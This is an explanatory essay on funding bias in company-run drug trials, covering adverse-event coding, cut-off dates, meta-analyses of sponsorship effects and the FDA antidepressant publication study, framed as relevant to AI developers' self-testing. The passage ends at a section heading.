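# Company-run drug trials and the selective reporting of harms, and what they imply for AI developers' tests of their own models

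## How a company-run drug trial turns patient records into a safety claim

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people to find out whether it works and what harm it does. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to run such trials and give the results to a government regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company, called the trial's *sponsor*, usually pays for the trial, plans it, holds the data and writes the report. Researchers have asked for decades whether the sponsor's control skews what doctors and patients read. They use the term *funding bias* for a systematic difference in results or conclusions between studies paid for by the manufacturer and other studies. AI developers also test their own models for danger and write the reports, so the history of drug trials is relevant to how far those reports should be trusted.

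Companies run drug trials because the law requires them to prove that their drugs are safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, in 1938 Congress began requiring companies to test a drug's safety before marketing it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required them to prove effectiveness as well. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains that the company tests the drug and submits the evidence, which the agency's physicians, statisticians and other scientists review. Apart from some limited research, the agency does no testing of its own. The company hoping to profit from the drug also pays to bring it through the process, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it for trials.

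*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) examined the registered studies of every new drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The share of studies sponsored by industry rose from 44.6% for the 2016 drugs to 80.4% for the 2024 drugs, with some dips between. The paper also found that 69.4% of the 2024 approvals rested on a single trial. Other studies of those drugs usually exist, but approval did not depend on a second trial confirming the first. Sponsors often take part in the research as well as paying for it. A review of 225 trials, cited in *Oncology with common sense*, found that companies were active in the design of 70% of them, the data analysis of 68% and the writing of 66%.

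### How a trial is built

Suppose a company has a new drug for type 2 diabetes. It recruits 2,000 patients and for one year gives 1,000 of them the drug and 1,000 a placebo (a dummy pill), on top of their usual treatment. A computer assigns patients to the two groups at random. Because of this *randomisation*, the groups should differ only by chance in age, diet and heart health, so a difference in their results that is too large to be explained by chance suggests that the drug caused it. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. This *blinding* keeps hopes and suspicions from influencing what patients report and what doctors record.

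Before the first patient joins, the company writes a *protocol*, the plan of the trial. It specifies a *primary outcome*, the main measurement the trial is designed to make (here, the change in blood sugar after a year), and some *secondary outcomes*, such as weight and blood pressure. It usually specifies harms less precisely. Staff record *adverse events*, which are any unwanted medical occurrences during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them. Nobody can list in advance what these will be.

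### One adverse event, from the clinic to the label

In week 50 a woman of 61 feels her chest tighten on the stairs. She goes to hospital, and the doctors keep her overnight.

The investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at the clinic, may not hear about a patient's symptom until the next visit, possibly weeks later. What the patient mentions then depends partly on whether staff ask an open question or go through a checklist of symptoms. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012) write in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* that investigators may also filter what they hear, especially if they believe the drug didn't cause the symptom. The sponsor chooses how staff should ask, but readers can seldom check that choice. In *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019) found that only 29% of 184 trial reports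 from four leading medical journals gave details of the prompts staff used.

If the investigator decides that the episode counts, they enter it in the *case report form*, the record of what happened to one patient, as "chest tightness, overnight admission". They may also grade its intensity from mild to severe and judge whether the drug caused it. A separate entry records whether the event was *serious*, which in drug trials means that it killed the patient, threatened their life, put or kept them in hospital, caused lasting disability or was a birth defect. A severe headache may not meet this definition, but the woman's mild chest tightness does because she spent the night in hospital.

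The sponsor designs the case report form, but it can change the entries only with a justification, the investigator's prior agreement and a written record, under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) guideline good clinical practice*, part of an international set of rules for running trials. Apart from the sponsor's own monitors and auditors, government inspectors and the ethics committee that approved the trial, hardly anyone can compare the form with the hospital's notes. For *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency*, researchers obtained the agency's files on 17 trials, 52,287 pages in all, and found no completed case report forms.

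Next, a coder who works for the sponsor translates the investigator's words into a term from a *coding dictionary*, today nearly always MedDRA. Some translation is unavoidable, since no one can count "L hip pain" and "hip pain w walking" together until they share a name. But MedDRA has more than 18,000 "preferred terms", the terms companies normally count, and the choice among them matters. The woman's event could become chest discomfort or angina. Coders are not supposed to infer a diagnosis from symptoms, so unless the investigator wrote "angina", her event will probably be recorded as chest discomfort, on a different row from the heart disease.

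Schroll and colleagues searched the literature on the reliability of this step and found only one study that had compared coders. Surprisingly, nobody had followed it up. In that study, two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of the same 260 events. Both were experienced coders but new to MedDRA, so practised users may well do better.

Companies also normally report only "treatment-emergent" events, those that began or got worse after the first dose. The review describes a study that identified at least 26 ways to apply this definition. On one set of test data, the methods' counts ranged from two to seven events. If the woman had mentioned a tight chest before her first pill, some of these methods would exclude her episode.

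The coded events then go into the tables of the *clinical study report*, the sponsor's full internal account of the trial, often thousands of pages long. The sponsor decides how to group and present the events, within limits. Under ICH E3, the FDA-published guideline for these reports, the complete tables must cover all adverse events, and a patient-by-patient listing must give both the coded term and the investigator's original words. The summary table in the body of the report may leave out events that affected fewer than 1% of the treated patients.

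The report then goes to the regulator. This is the first time outsiders with real power see it, and they can undo some of the sponsor's choices. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes how FDA reviewers built 104 standard groupings of related terms that MedDRA lists separately. If one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the two cases are counted on separate rows, and the drug seems to disturb sleep less often than it does. A reviewer with the patient-level data can combine the rows.

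Readers of the journal article see only what the sponsor, often with academic co-authors, decides to include. Phillips and colleagues found that 89% of the reports they examined gave only a subset of the adverse events collected. About a quarter selected events by a frequency threshold and nearly as many by seriousness. Others selected them by severity or by whether someone had judged the event related to the drug. Only a little over half of these trials had any industry funding, so leaving events out is common practice in medical journals generally and does not by itself show that a company is hiding something. But because the practice is so common, readers cannot tell from the article whether an omission had a motive.

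The last step is the label, the official text on the drug's benefits and risks. The company proposes the wording and the FDA must approve it. Listing an event as a side effect requires one more judgement, that the drug plausibly caused it. Anyone can read the label, but it includes the woman's night in hospital only as part of a percentage, if at all.

### How the cut-off date changes the answer

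Each of these choices can change the final numbers. The easiest to follow is the date on which counting stops. Suppose that by week 52 of the invented trial, 20 patients on the drug and 8 on placebo have had a serious heart problem. The *relative risk* is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. Here that is 20 in 1,000 divided by 8 in 1,000, or 2.5. Chance could have produced some of that gap, so statisticians add a *95% confidence interval*, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. In this case it runs from 1.11 to 5.65. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Because the whole interval is above 1, the company would have to report a statistically significant increase in heart problems.

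If the company stops counting heart problems at week 40 but keeps measuring blood sugar until week 52, it excludes eight later events in the drug group and two in the placebo group. The woman's event is one of those eight if her coder classified it as a heart problem. That leaves 12 events in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group.

| What the company counts | Drug, of 1,000 | Placebo, of 1,000 | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
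|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, to week 52 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.11 to 5.65 |
| All patients, to week 40 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.75 to 5.31 |
| On treatment only, to week 52 | 14 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.81 to 4.93 |
| On treatment only, to week 40 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.54 to 4.20 |

With the earlier date, the interval includes 1, so the company can truthfully write that it found no significant difference in heart problems. The drug is no safer, and even on the shortened count twice as many patients on the drug had heart trouble. The result changed mostly because the earlier date leaves out ten of the 28 events, which means there is less information. The ends of the interval are the relative risk divided and multiplied by *e* to the power 1.96 × *s*, where *s* is very nearly √(1/20 + 1/8) for the full count and √(1/12 + 1/6) for the short one. These values of *s* depend on the number of events and hardly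 at all on the number of patients.

The lower half of the table shows another choice. An *intention-to-treat analysis* counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even after they stop taking the pills. An *on-treatment analysis* counts only events that happen while patients take the drug or within a short window afterwards. The narrower count is reasonable in one respect, because events long after the last pill may be unrelated to the drug and can obscure a real effect. But people often stop a drug because it is making them ill. If the woman had stopped her pills in week 45 because she felt unwell, an on-treatment count with a two-week window would have missed any event more than two weeks later. Under ICH E3, sponsors should assess results for everyone randomised, or at least everyone with a measurement during the study, as well as for those who finished. Phillips and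 colleagues found that 29% of published reports analysed harms in all randomised patients and 41% in those who took at least one dose, while 9% did not specify.

### Why harms are easier to lose than benefits

Companies choose the size of a trial so that it can detect the benefit. In the diabetes trial, all 2,000 patients supply a blood sugar reading, but only 28 have a heart problem. If the drug doubled the risk of heart problems from 8 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000, a trial of this size would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. Statisticians call that chance the trial's *power*, and they usually aim for 80% or 90% when testing for benefits. Rarer harms may not turn up at all. If 1,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of 1,000 patients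 would have no cases.

"No significant difference" in a small trial is weak evidence of safety, though articles often present it as more. Phillips and colleagues examine one example, a trial with 171 patients in its safety analysis. In that trial, 16.7% of patients on the drug clopidogrel and 21.8% of those on placebo had at least one adverse event, and the article reported no significant increase. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points fewer on clopidogrel to 6.6 points more, so the data could not rule out a fair-sized increase. The test had 13% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed. It is more useful to look at the upper end of the interval, as *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* recommends, and ask whether a harm that large would be acceptable.

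Harms are also varied, so the sponsor can choose how to group them. It could list the 20 heart problems in the drug group as 7 heart attacks, 6 cases of angina, 4 of chest discomfort and 3 of irregular heartbeat. Together they would affect 2% of the treated patients, but no row would reach 1%, so none would have to appear in the summary table. A reader with the full report could still find them in the separate lists of serious events, but would have to think to add them up. Benefits are harder to split up this way because the protocol fixes the primary outcome beforehand. There is often no public plan for analyzing harms, and only 31% of the 184 articles specified any analysis of adverse events in their methods.

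Honest mistakes in recording harms such as chest pain also tend to make a drug look safer. When coders make mistakes at random, equally often in both groups, a real difference between the groups tends to shrink. Careless measurement of blood sugar can hide the drug's benefit in the same way and keep the company from winning approval.

### Fabrication, selective reporting and favourable design

A sponsor that wanted a reassuring result from the diabetes trial could get one in several ways, and an outsider might detect each of them differently.

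The company could fabricate data, for example by deleting the woman's form or inventing healthy patients. Inspectors can find this by comparing the forms with hospital records. The company could also use *selective reporting*, which means publishing some results and leaving out or recasting others, depending on what they show, without falsifying any records. For instance, if patients' weight improved but their blood sugar did not, the company might present weight as the main result without mentioning that the main outcome had changed. This is called *outcome switching*, and detecting it requires the trial's protocol and often the full report.

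The company could also design the trial to make the drug look safer and then report every result. It might exclude anyone with a history of heart disease, stop after twelve weeks or never ask about chest pain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives concerns about the choice of comparison treatment and eligible patients, as well as selective reporting of favourable results, as reasons to disclose the funder's role. Readers can often see a favourable design in the protocol, but later analysis cannot recover events that the trial did not record.

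How much trial data an outsider needs depends on the reporting problem they are trying to detect. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) examines this question from inside ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials. An entry made before a trial starts is enough to show that the trial exists and that its outcomes later changed. A posted table of results can show what an article left out. But researchers found the miscoded events in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, only because they obtained original case report forms. A data set already coded by the company would have contained the same errors.

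If the company set the cut-off date at week 40 in the protocol, before anyone had seen a result, the early date is a design choice, though perhaps a poor one. If it picked week 40 after learning when the late heart problems occurred, that is selective reporting. The published numbers would be identical in both cases. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* describes how an undisclosed cut-off date kept some events out of the journal article on Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx. To judge a case like that, one has to know who chose the date, when they chose it, and what they had already seen.

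## Do trials paid for by the manufacturer report better results?

A single journal article rarely reveals whether the sponsor chose the dose, the cut-off date or the wording to get the result it wanted. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have looked for patterns across many trials by sorting them by who paid and counting how often the results in each group favoured the drug. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that there are now hundreds of such studies.

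Trials are fairly easy to sort by funder, since most articles declare their funding. Comparing the results is harder because companies and universities run different trials. They may test different drugs, at different stages of development, against different alternatives, and any of these differences could produce a gap in results even if no one distorted the findings.

### Counting favourable results

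A systematic review published in 2003 gathered 30 studies of this question. It pooled 18 comparisons and found an odds ratio of 4.05 in the sponsor's favour (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). When an outcome is common, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood, so this figure doesn't mean that sponsored research was four times as likely to favour the drug. In one of the pooled studies, 181 of 209 trials with industry funding (87%) had positive outcomes, against 62 of 96 without it (65%). The industry-funded trials were about a third more likely to be positive, yet the odds ratio is about 3.5. The pooled figure also includes seven comparisons from economic studies, which assess whether a drug is worth its price.

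Later reviews used the simpler ratio of the two shares, where 1 means no difference. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published one in 2012 and updated it in 2017. The 2012 version drew on 48 papers, and *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises it for family doctors. The update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Both versions cover medical devices as well as drugs.

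| Feature of the study | 2012 review: ratio (95% interval) | 2017 review: ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.24 (1.14 to 1.35), 14 papers | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37), 25 papers |
| Favourable harms results | 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27), 3 papers | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), 4 papers |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.44), 21 papers | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), 29 papers |
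| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01), 5 papers | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), 6 papers |

The efficacy figure hardly changed between the two reviews. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

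These ratios measure how often studies favour a drug, not how much benefit they find. A trial in which the drug barely beats placebo counts the same as one in which it cures nearly everybody. Nineteen papers in the 2017 review examined the size of the benefit, but their results and ways of reporting them varied too much for the reviewers to combine.

The last row concerns *spin*, where the results section is accurate but the conclusion claims more than the results support. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean they matched in about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies. The 2012 and 2017 estimates are practically the same, although the 2012 interval just includes 1 and the 2017 interval just excludes it. Seehusen and Koren give a safety example in which sponsored studies were more likely than others to conclude that corticosteroids were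 safe. Readers can catch spin by checking the tables against the conclusion.

### The thin evidence on harms

The harms row matters most for judging safety, but its evidence is by far the weakest. In 2012 it was based on three papers covering 561 studies. Sponsored studies were nearly twice as likely to report reassuring results on harms, and the whole confidence interval was well above 1. In 2017 the row was based on four papers, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

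The interval became almost four times as wide on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, although more data normally narrows an interval. The most likely reason is that the papers disagreed, because the usual methods of pooling widen the interval when studies conflict. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low.

Cochrane's summary nevertheless describes the harms results of sponsored and other studies as "similar". In the 2018 journal version, which has the same title, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues report "no difference". The numbers support neither description. The estimate of 1.37 is higher than the one for efficacy but far less certain. Sponsored studies might be a third less likely than others to report reassuring harms results, or nearly three times as likely. The clopidogrel article made the same mistake when it treated a weak comparison as a reassuring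 one. The 2012 figure does not firmly support the opposite claim either, because it came from only three papers.

Counting trial results is also a poor way to study harms, because a small trial that finds no significant rise in heart attacks may count as favorable to the drug.

One drug class does show a marked difference. The 2003 review described 13 studies of whether "third-generation" contraceptive pills caused more blood clots in the veins than older pills. Eight of the nine studies without industry funding found a higher risk, and the combined estimate from all nine was 2.4 times the risk with older pills. None of the four industry-funded studies found a higher risk, and their combined estimate was 1.1 times. A later analysis of mostly the same studies found a smaller gap, with odds ratios of 2.3 for studies without industry funding and 1.3 for those with it. These were mostly observational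 studies, in which women and their doctors had chosen the pill, so differences between the women could account for some of the disagreement. Still, both groups of studies examined the same harm, and a woman's decision could easily have depended on which group her doctor had read.

### Why sponsored trials pass the quality checks

Reviewers would notice if sponsored trials were simply careless, because they use a standard set of questions to judge a trial's *risk of bias*. They check whether the investigators assigned patients at random, whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, whether patients and doctors stayed blinded, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the investigators reported all the outcomes they had measured.

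Sponsored trials do at least as well on these checks as other trials. None of the 13 studies of methods in the 2003 review found sponsored trials to be worse. The 2017 Cochrane reviewers found no difference on four of the five questions. On the fifth, blinding, sponsored trials did better, with a ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50).

Money is part of the reason. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage kind that usually supports drug approval. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. The two figures cover somewhat different kinds of trial, but a company can clearly afford central randomisation, regular audits and enough patients.

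Better-run trials can still give more flattering answers because the checks mostly test whether a trial answers its question properly, not whether the question was fair. Suppose the maker of the diabetes drug compares it with a rival's drug at half the rival's usual dose. It randomises perfectly, keeps everyone blinded, loses no patients to follow-up and publishes every outcome. The trial would get full marks, but it would show only that the new drug beats a dose of the rival drug that nobody should be prescribing. The checks also don't cover trials that are never published in a journal, or the wording of a trial's conclusion.

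Reviewers also found no difference on the one check that seems aimed at selective reporting, whether authors reported all their outcomes. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because reviewers often have only the published article. Checking the companies' own files is a stricter test.

### Better drugs and weaker opponents

Sponsored trials may favour the drug more often because they test better drugs, which would be an innocent explanation for the whole pattern. Companies drop weak candidates early, because late-stage trials are too expensive to run on drugs that will probably fail. Academics may prefer to test treatments that doctors disagree about.

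The 2003 reviewers doubted that company-funded trials report better results because companies choose to test more effective drugs, since researchers had shown little ability to predict how trials would turn out. More recent evidence partly supports that explanation. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that companies fund trials of more effective psychiatric drugs than academics and governments do. Some of the gap in the simple tallies is therefore not due to bias.

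But Oostrom also found that sponsors test their drugs against weaker competitors. The 2003 review gives examples from other fields. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, 60% of industry-sponsored trials tested a new treatment against placebo or no treatment, compared with 21% of publicly funded trials. When the doses in trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers weren't equivalent, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher dose. Research funded by the company that marketed the antifungal drug fluconazole compared it with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly.

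A sponsor can also choose a question whose answer it already knows. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, it can run a trial comparing weight gain on that drug with weight gain on a drug known to cause a lot. Every number in the resulting article may be correct, but the literature as a whole ends up with many comparisons that the sponsor expected to win and few that it expected to lose.

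Spin and the habit of leaving disappointing trials unpublished could also explain why manufacturer-funded trials report better results, and all of the explanations could be true at once. Researchers can't separate them by counting favourable results. They need to compare trials that test the same drug against the same treatment or placebo and differ only in their sponsor.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

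The makers of the newer antipsychotics, which doctors use mainly for schizophrenia, kept testing their drugs against each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined the company-funded trials. The researchers replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B". Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favoured.

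The sponsor's own drug was reported as better in 27 of the 30 trials. Different companies had tested the same pairs of drugs and reached opposite conclusions. These contradictions are hard to explain by saying that companies invest only in good drugs, though they may well do so, because olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone.

The result has limits. The doctors rated abstracts, where spin has most effect, and a score of 4 counted as a win even though it meant the drugs were about equal apart from minor advantages. The drugs also differ somewhat. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found a ranking instead of the circle, with olanzapine more effective than risperidone and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. Some of the sponsors' wins were therefore justified, but a ranking can't explain why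 companies comparing the same two drugs each found their own to be better.

Heres and colleagues then read the full articles, knowing the sponsors, to see how sponsorship might have affected the results. Dosing was the most obvious possible explanation. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working better. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses of risperidone than its maker did. A sponsor can therefore make a rival's drug look more harmful by giving too much of it, without inventing any side effects. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.

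Other methods were less visible. In some trials, the sponsor's drug counted as no worse than its rival if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. Reports of adverse events seemed selective and sometimes left out information on very likely side effects, such as weight gain with olanzapine. One abstract gave the statistical significance of a side-effect comparison that favored the sponsor's drug, but not of those that favored its rival.

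Heres and colleagues call most of the problems subtle and don't accuse the companies of setting out to mislead. They acknowledge that proving any one of these choices changed a result would require repeating the trial without it. They also suggest that a sponsor could ask the rival company to recommend the dose of its own drug, which would be sensible and inexpensive.

Oostrom applied the same idea to a much larger set of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding.

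The method needs some explanation, because it is what deals with the confounding. In trials of paroxetine against placebo where paroxetine's manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The *sponsorship effect* is the difference between those gaps, 14 points. The drug and its opponent are the same in both sets, so neither a better drug nor a weaker opponent can account for it. Some of these comparisons rest on a single trial, so no one of them proves much. Oostrom combines them all in a regression:

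*y* = α + β × *Sponsor* + γ*X* + *G* + ε

*y* is how well a drug did in a trial, usually relative to placebo or to the least effective treatment. *Sponsor* is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved and 0 if not. *X* covers the year and the rating scale, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The important term is *G*, a separate baseline for each drug within each pair of drugs, which ensures that β, the sponsorship effect, comes only from comparing a drug's results across trials that tested it against the same alternative.

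Oostrom estimated that manufacturer sponsorship increased a drug's reported advantage over the treatment it was compared with by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, from a base of 24%. To rule out lucky early results as the explanation, Oostrom repeated the analysis using only trials run after the drug's approval. The effect fell by about 15% but remained.

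The effect was largest where the only difference was which company paid. It was 83% of the average advantage when the comparison trial was funded by a rival company, and 39% when the comparison trial had no industry funding. We would expect this if the sponsor's interest drives the results, since a rival would like the drug to do badly while a university has less reason to care. It also counts against the idea that companies just run more careful trials and so detect benefits that academics miss, because a competitor's trials should be equally careful.

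It is less clear how the effect arises. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had picked favourable doses, trial lengths or patients, as far as the data recorded these features. The recorded features explained about 4% of the effect, but the interval reached 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. The apparent conflict with what Heres and colleagues noticed about doses may not be real, because most of Oostrom's trials were of antidepressants, and the effect in the antipsychotic trials alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

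Unpublished trials seem to matter more. Adding the 77 that Oostrom had data on, once each, reduced the effect by 20%. Under stronger assumptions about how many others exist, it fell by about 50% or even 90%. The 90% figure is weak evidence because it requires counting each known unpublished trial 19 times, as a stand-in for trials nobody has seen, and Oostrom calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope. If the figure is roughly right, though, the published record would mislead even if most of the published trials were honest, because chance makes some trials come out better than others and a company could publish only the better ones. Inspecting a single trial would not reveal that selection.

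Oostrom's data concern benefits only. They can't show whether sponsors also under-report harms.

### Statins, where the pattern disappears

The best-known contrary result comes from statins, the drugs that lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol. An earlier analysis of 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug, described in Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Funder bias in trial outcomes*, had found the usual pattern, with industry-sponsored trials more often favouring the drug under test, even when they seemed well designed. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, suspected that this pattern had been misinterpreted. Some statins are stronger than others, and higher doses lower cholesterol more, so a company with a strong statin will win most of its trials fairly.

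They also objected to counting favourable results at all. A trial is biased if it misstates the size of an effect. A higher share of favourable results doesn't establish bias, because the favoured drugs may really be better by the amount the trials report.

To measure bias as they defined it, they used a *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials that compare different pairs of treatments. If drug A and drug B have each been tested against placebo in separate trials, the method can estimate how A compares with B. They included 183 trials, treated each statin at each dose separately, and tested whether the 146 industry-sponsored trials found larger drops in cholesterol than the other 37. The average difference was 1.77 mg/dL, but plausible values ranged from 11.12 in one direction to 7.66 in the other, so there was no clear sign of bias.

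They acknowledge that this range is wide, but reply that the estimates from the two groups of trials were also similar when compared drug by drug and dose by dose. This comparison adds only a little support, because there were few independent trials and their estimates were uncertain, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

Statin trials may well still be less biased than antidepressant trials. A laboratory measures LDL cholesterol from a blood sample, whereas a psychiatrist scores depression by watching and questioning the patient. Doctors know how the effect of statins rises with dose, so an unfair dose would be easy to spot. The companies tested their drugs against rivals' licensed doses, and Naci and colleagues saw little sign that the companies had withheld results. Their objection to counting wins is valid against the older tallies but not against Oostrom, who measured the size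 of the effect and held the drugs constant.

The statin result is least informative about harms. Naci and colleagues chose cholesterol partly because it is hard to distort, and said that a more subjective outcome, such as heart attacks, would have made sponsorship bias difficult to separate from other flaws. They would have liked to examine deaths, but nearly all the trials that reported deaths had industry funding, which left too little to compare them with. Recording an adverse event is much more like scoring depression than measuring cholesterol, because someone must notice the event, judge it serious and code it correctly.

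Other research has also failed to find the usual pattern. *Nonindustry-sponsored preclinical studies on statins*, a meta-analysis, found that the drugs looked more effective in animal experiments that companies had not paid for. A plausible explanation is that academics gain from striking findings, while a company that is misled by its animal studies will waste a fortune on human trials. A sponsor's interest in a flattering answer probably depends on whom the study is meant to persuade. More recently, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 trials in hand surgery, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

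The current guidance, *SPIRIT 2025*, treats the link between industry funding and favourable conclusions as established, but says only that industry-funded trials "might also report more favourable results".

### Fluoxetine in children

The antidepressant fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, was first tested as a new drug. Later, other companies used it as the established treatment in trials of their own products. *The loss of efficacy of fluoxetine in pediatric depression*, by Plöderl, Lyus and colleagues, compared its results in the two kinds of trial.

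The comparison used a depression scale for children that runs from 17 to 113 points. Fluoxetine beat placebo by 5.72 points (3.50 to 7.93) in trials where it was the new drug, and by 1.85 points (0.67 to 3.02) in trials where it was the comparator. The difference between these two results is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = .003). A 2021 Cochrane review had treated differences of less than 5 points as too small to matter to patients, so by that standard fluoxetine's benefit was large enough to matter only in the trials where it was the new drug.

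Plöderl and colleagues call this *novelty bias*, and sponsorship contributes to it. A manufacturer testing its new drug, usually against placebo, has a strong reason to want a large effect, while a competitor that includes the same drug in a trial years later does not. Plöderl and colleagues cite a reanalysis of two of the fluoxetine trials in children for the likely mechanisms, which include the choice of outcomes and time points and the handling of patients who dropped out.

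Their other possible explanation is patients' expectations, which requires no bias on anyone's part. In a simple trial of a drug against placebo, a patient has a 50% chance of getting placebo. One later trial assigned children to one of two doses of a newer drug, to fluoxetine, or to placebo, so the chance was only 25%. Patients who think they are probably taking a real drug may improve more on placebo, which shrinks the gap between drug and placebo. Across antidepressant trials in children, that gap was 0.22 standard deviations where the chance of placebo was 50%, and 0.12 in all trials taken together. The comparison of fluoxetine's two roles can't separate the effect of expectations from that of sponsorship, because the role and the number of treatment groups tend to change together. When Oostrom compared only trials in adults that tested exactly the same set of drugs, the sponsorship effect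 stayed about the same size, though it was measured less precisely, so expectations are unlikely to explain all of it.

Part of fluoxetine's apparent decline comes from a single small trial. Two earlier network meta-analyses had put the drug's benefit in children at about 0.5 standard deviations, while the 2021 review put it at about 0.2. Researchers traced the difference to a trial that compared fluoxetine with an older antidepressant, nortriptyline, and reported an unusually large effect. Through the network, this result had raised the estimate of fluoxetine's benefit over placebo. It does not explain the gap between 5.72 and 1.85 points, which comes from direct comparisons with placebo.

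The decline over time is less certain than the difference between roles. Plöderl and colleagues found no statistically significant trend by year (*P* = .13). Two of the four researchers declare interests of their own. One co-founded a company that helps patients come off antidepressants, and the other receives royalties from books about psychiatric drugs.

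## Comparing journal articles with the unpublished trial reports

Sponsored and independent trials of the same drug can differ in their patients, their clinics and what the patients expect, so a gap in their results always has more than one possible explanation. Comparing two accounts of a single trial avoids this problem. One account is the journal article that doctors read, and the other is a document most doctors never see, such as the clinical study report the company sends to a regulator or the regulator's own review of the evidence. Because both describe the same patients taking the same pills, if the article reports a larger benefit or fewer deaths, the difference arose when someone analysed the data or decided what to publish.

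The FDA's files are a good standard for checking how journal articles report a drug's benefits. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of an application, and that the protocol must state in advance how the company will measure and analyse the results. The company must then report the results of those planned analyses and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse again. It therefore can't drop a disappointing trial or switch to a more favourable outcome without the agency noticing.

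### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the company if they couldn't find one.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article found |
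|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials included those that found no significant benefit on the primary outcome but did find one on several secondary outcomes.

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) presented their trial as a success, whereas the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The difference comes partly from the unpublished trials and partly from 11 articles that highlighted a positive result as if it were the primary outcome. In each of those 11 trials, the primary outcome in the protocol had shown no significant benefit. Two of the articles gave the nonsignificant result little prominence, and nine left it out.

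Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had never submitted the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. Neither point does much to excuse the 11 recast trials, because authors choose which result to present as the main one.

### How the published benefit grew by a third

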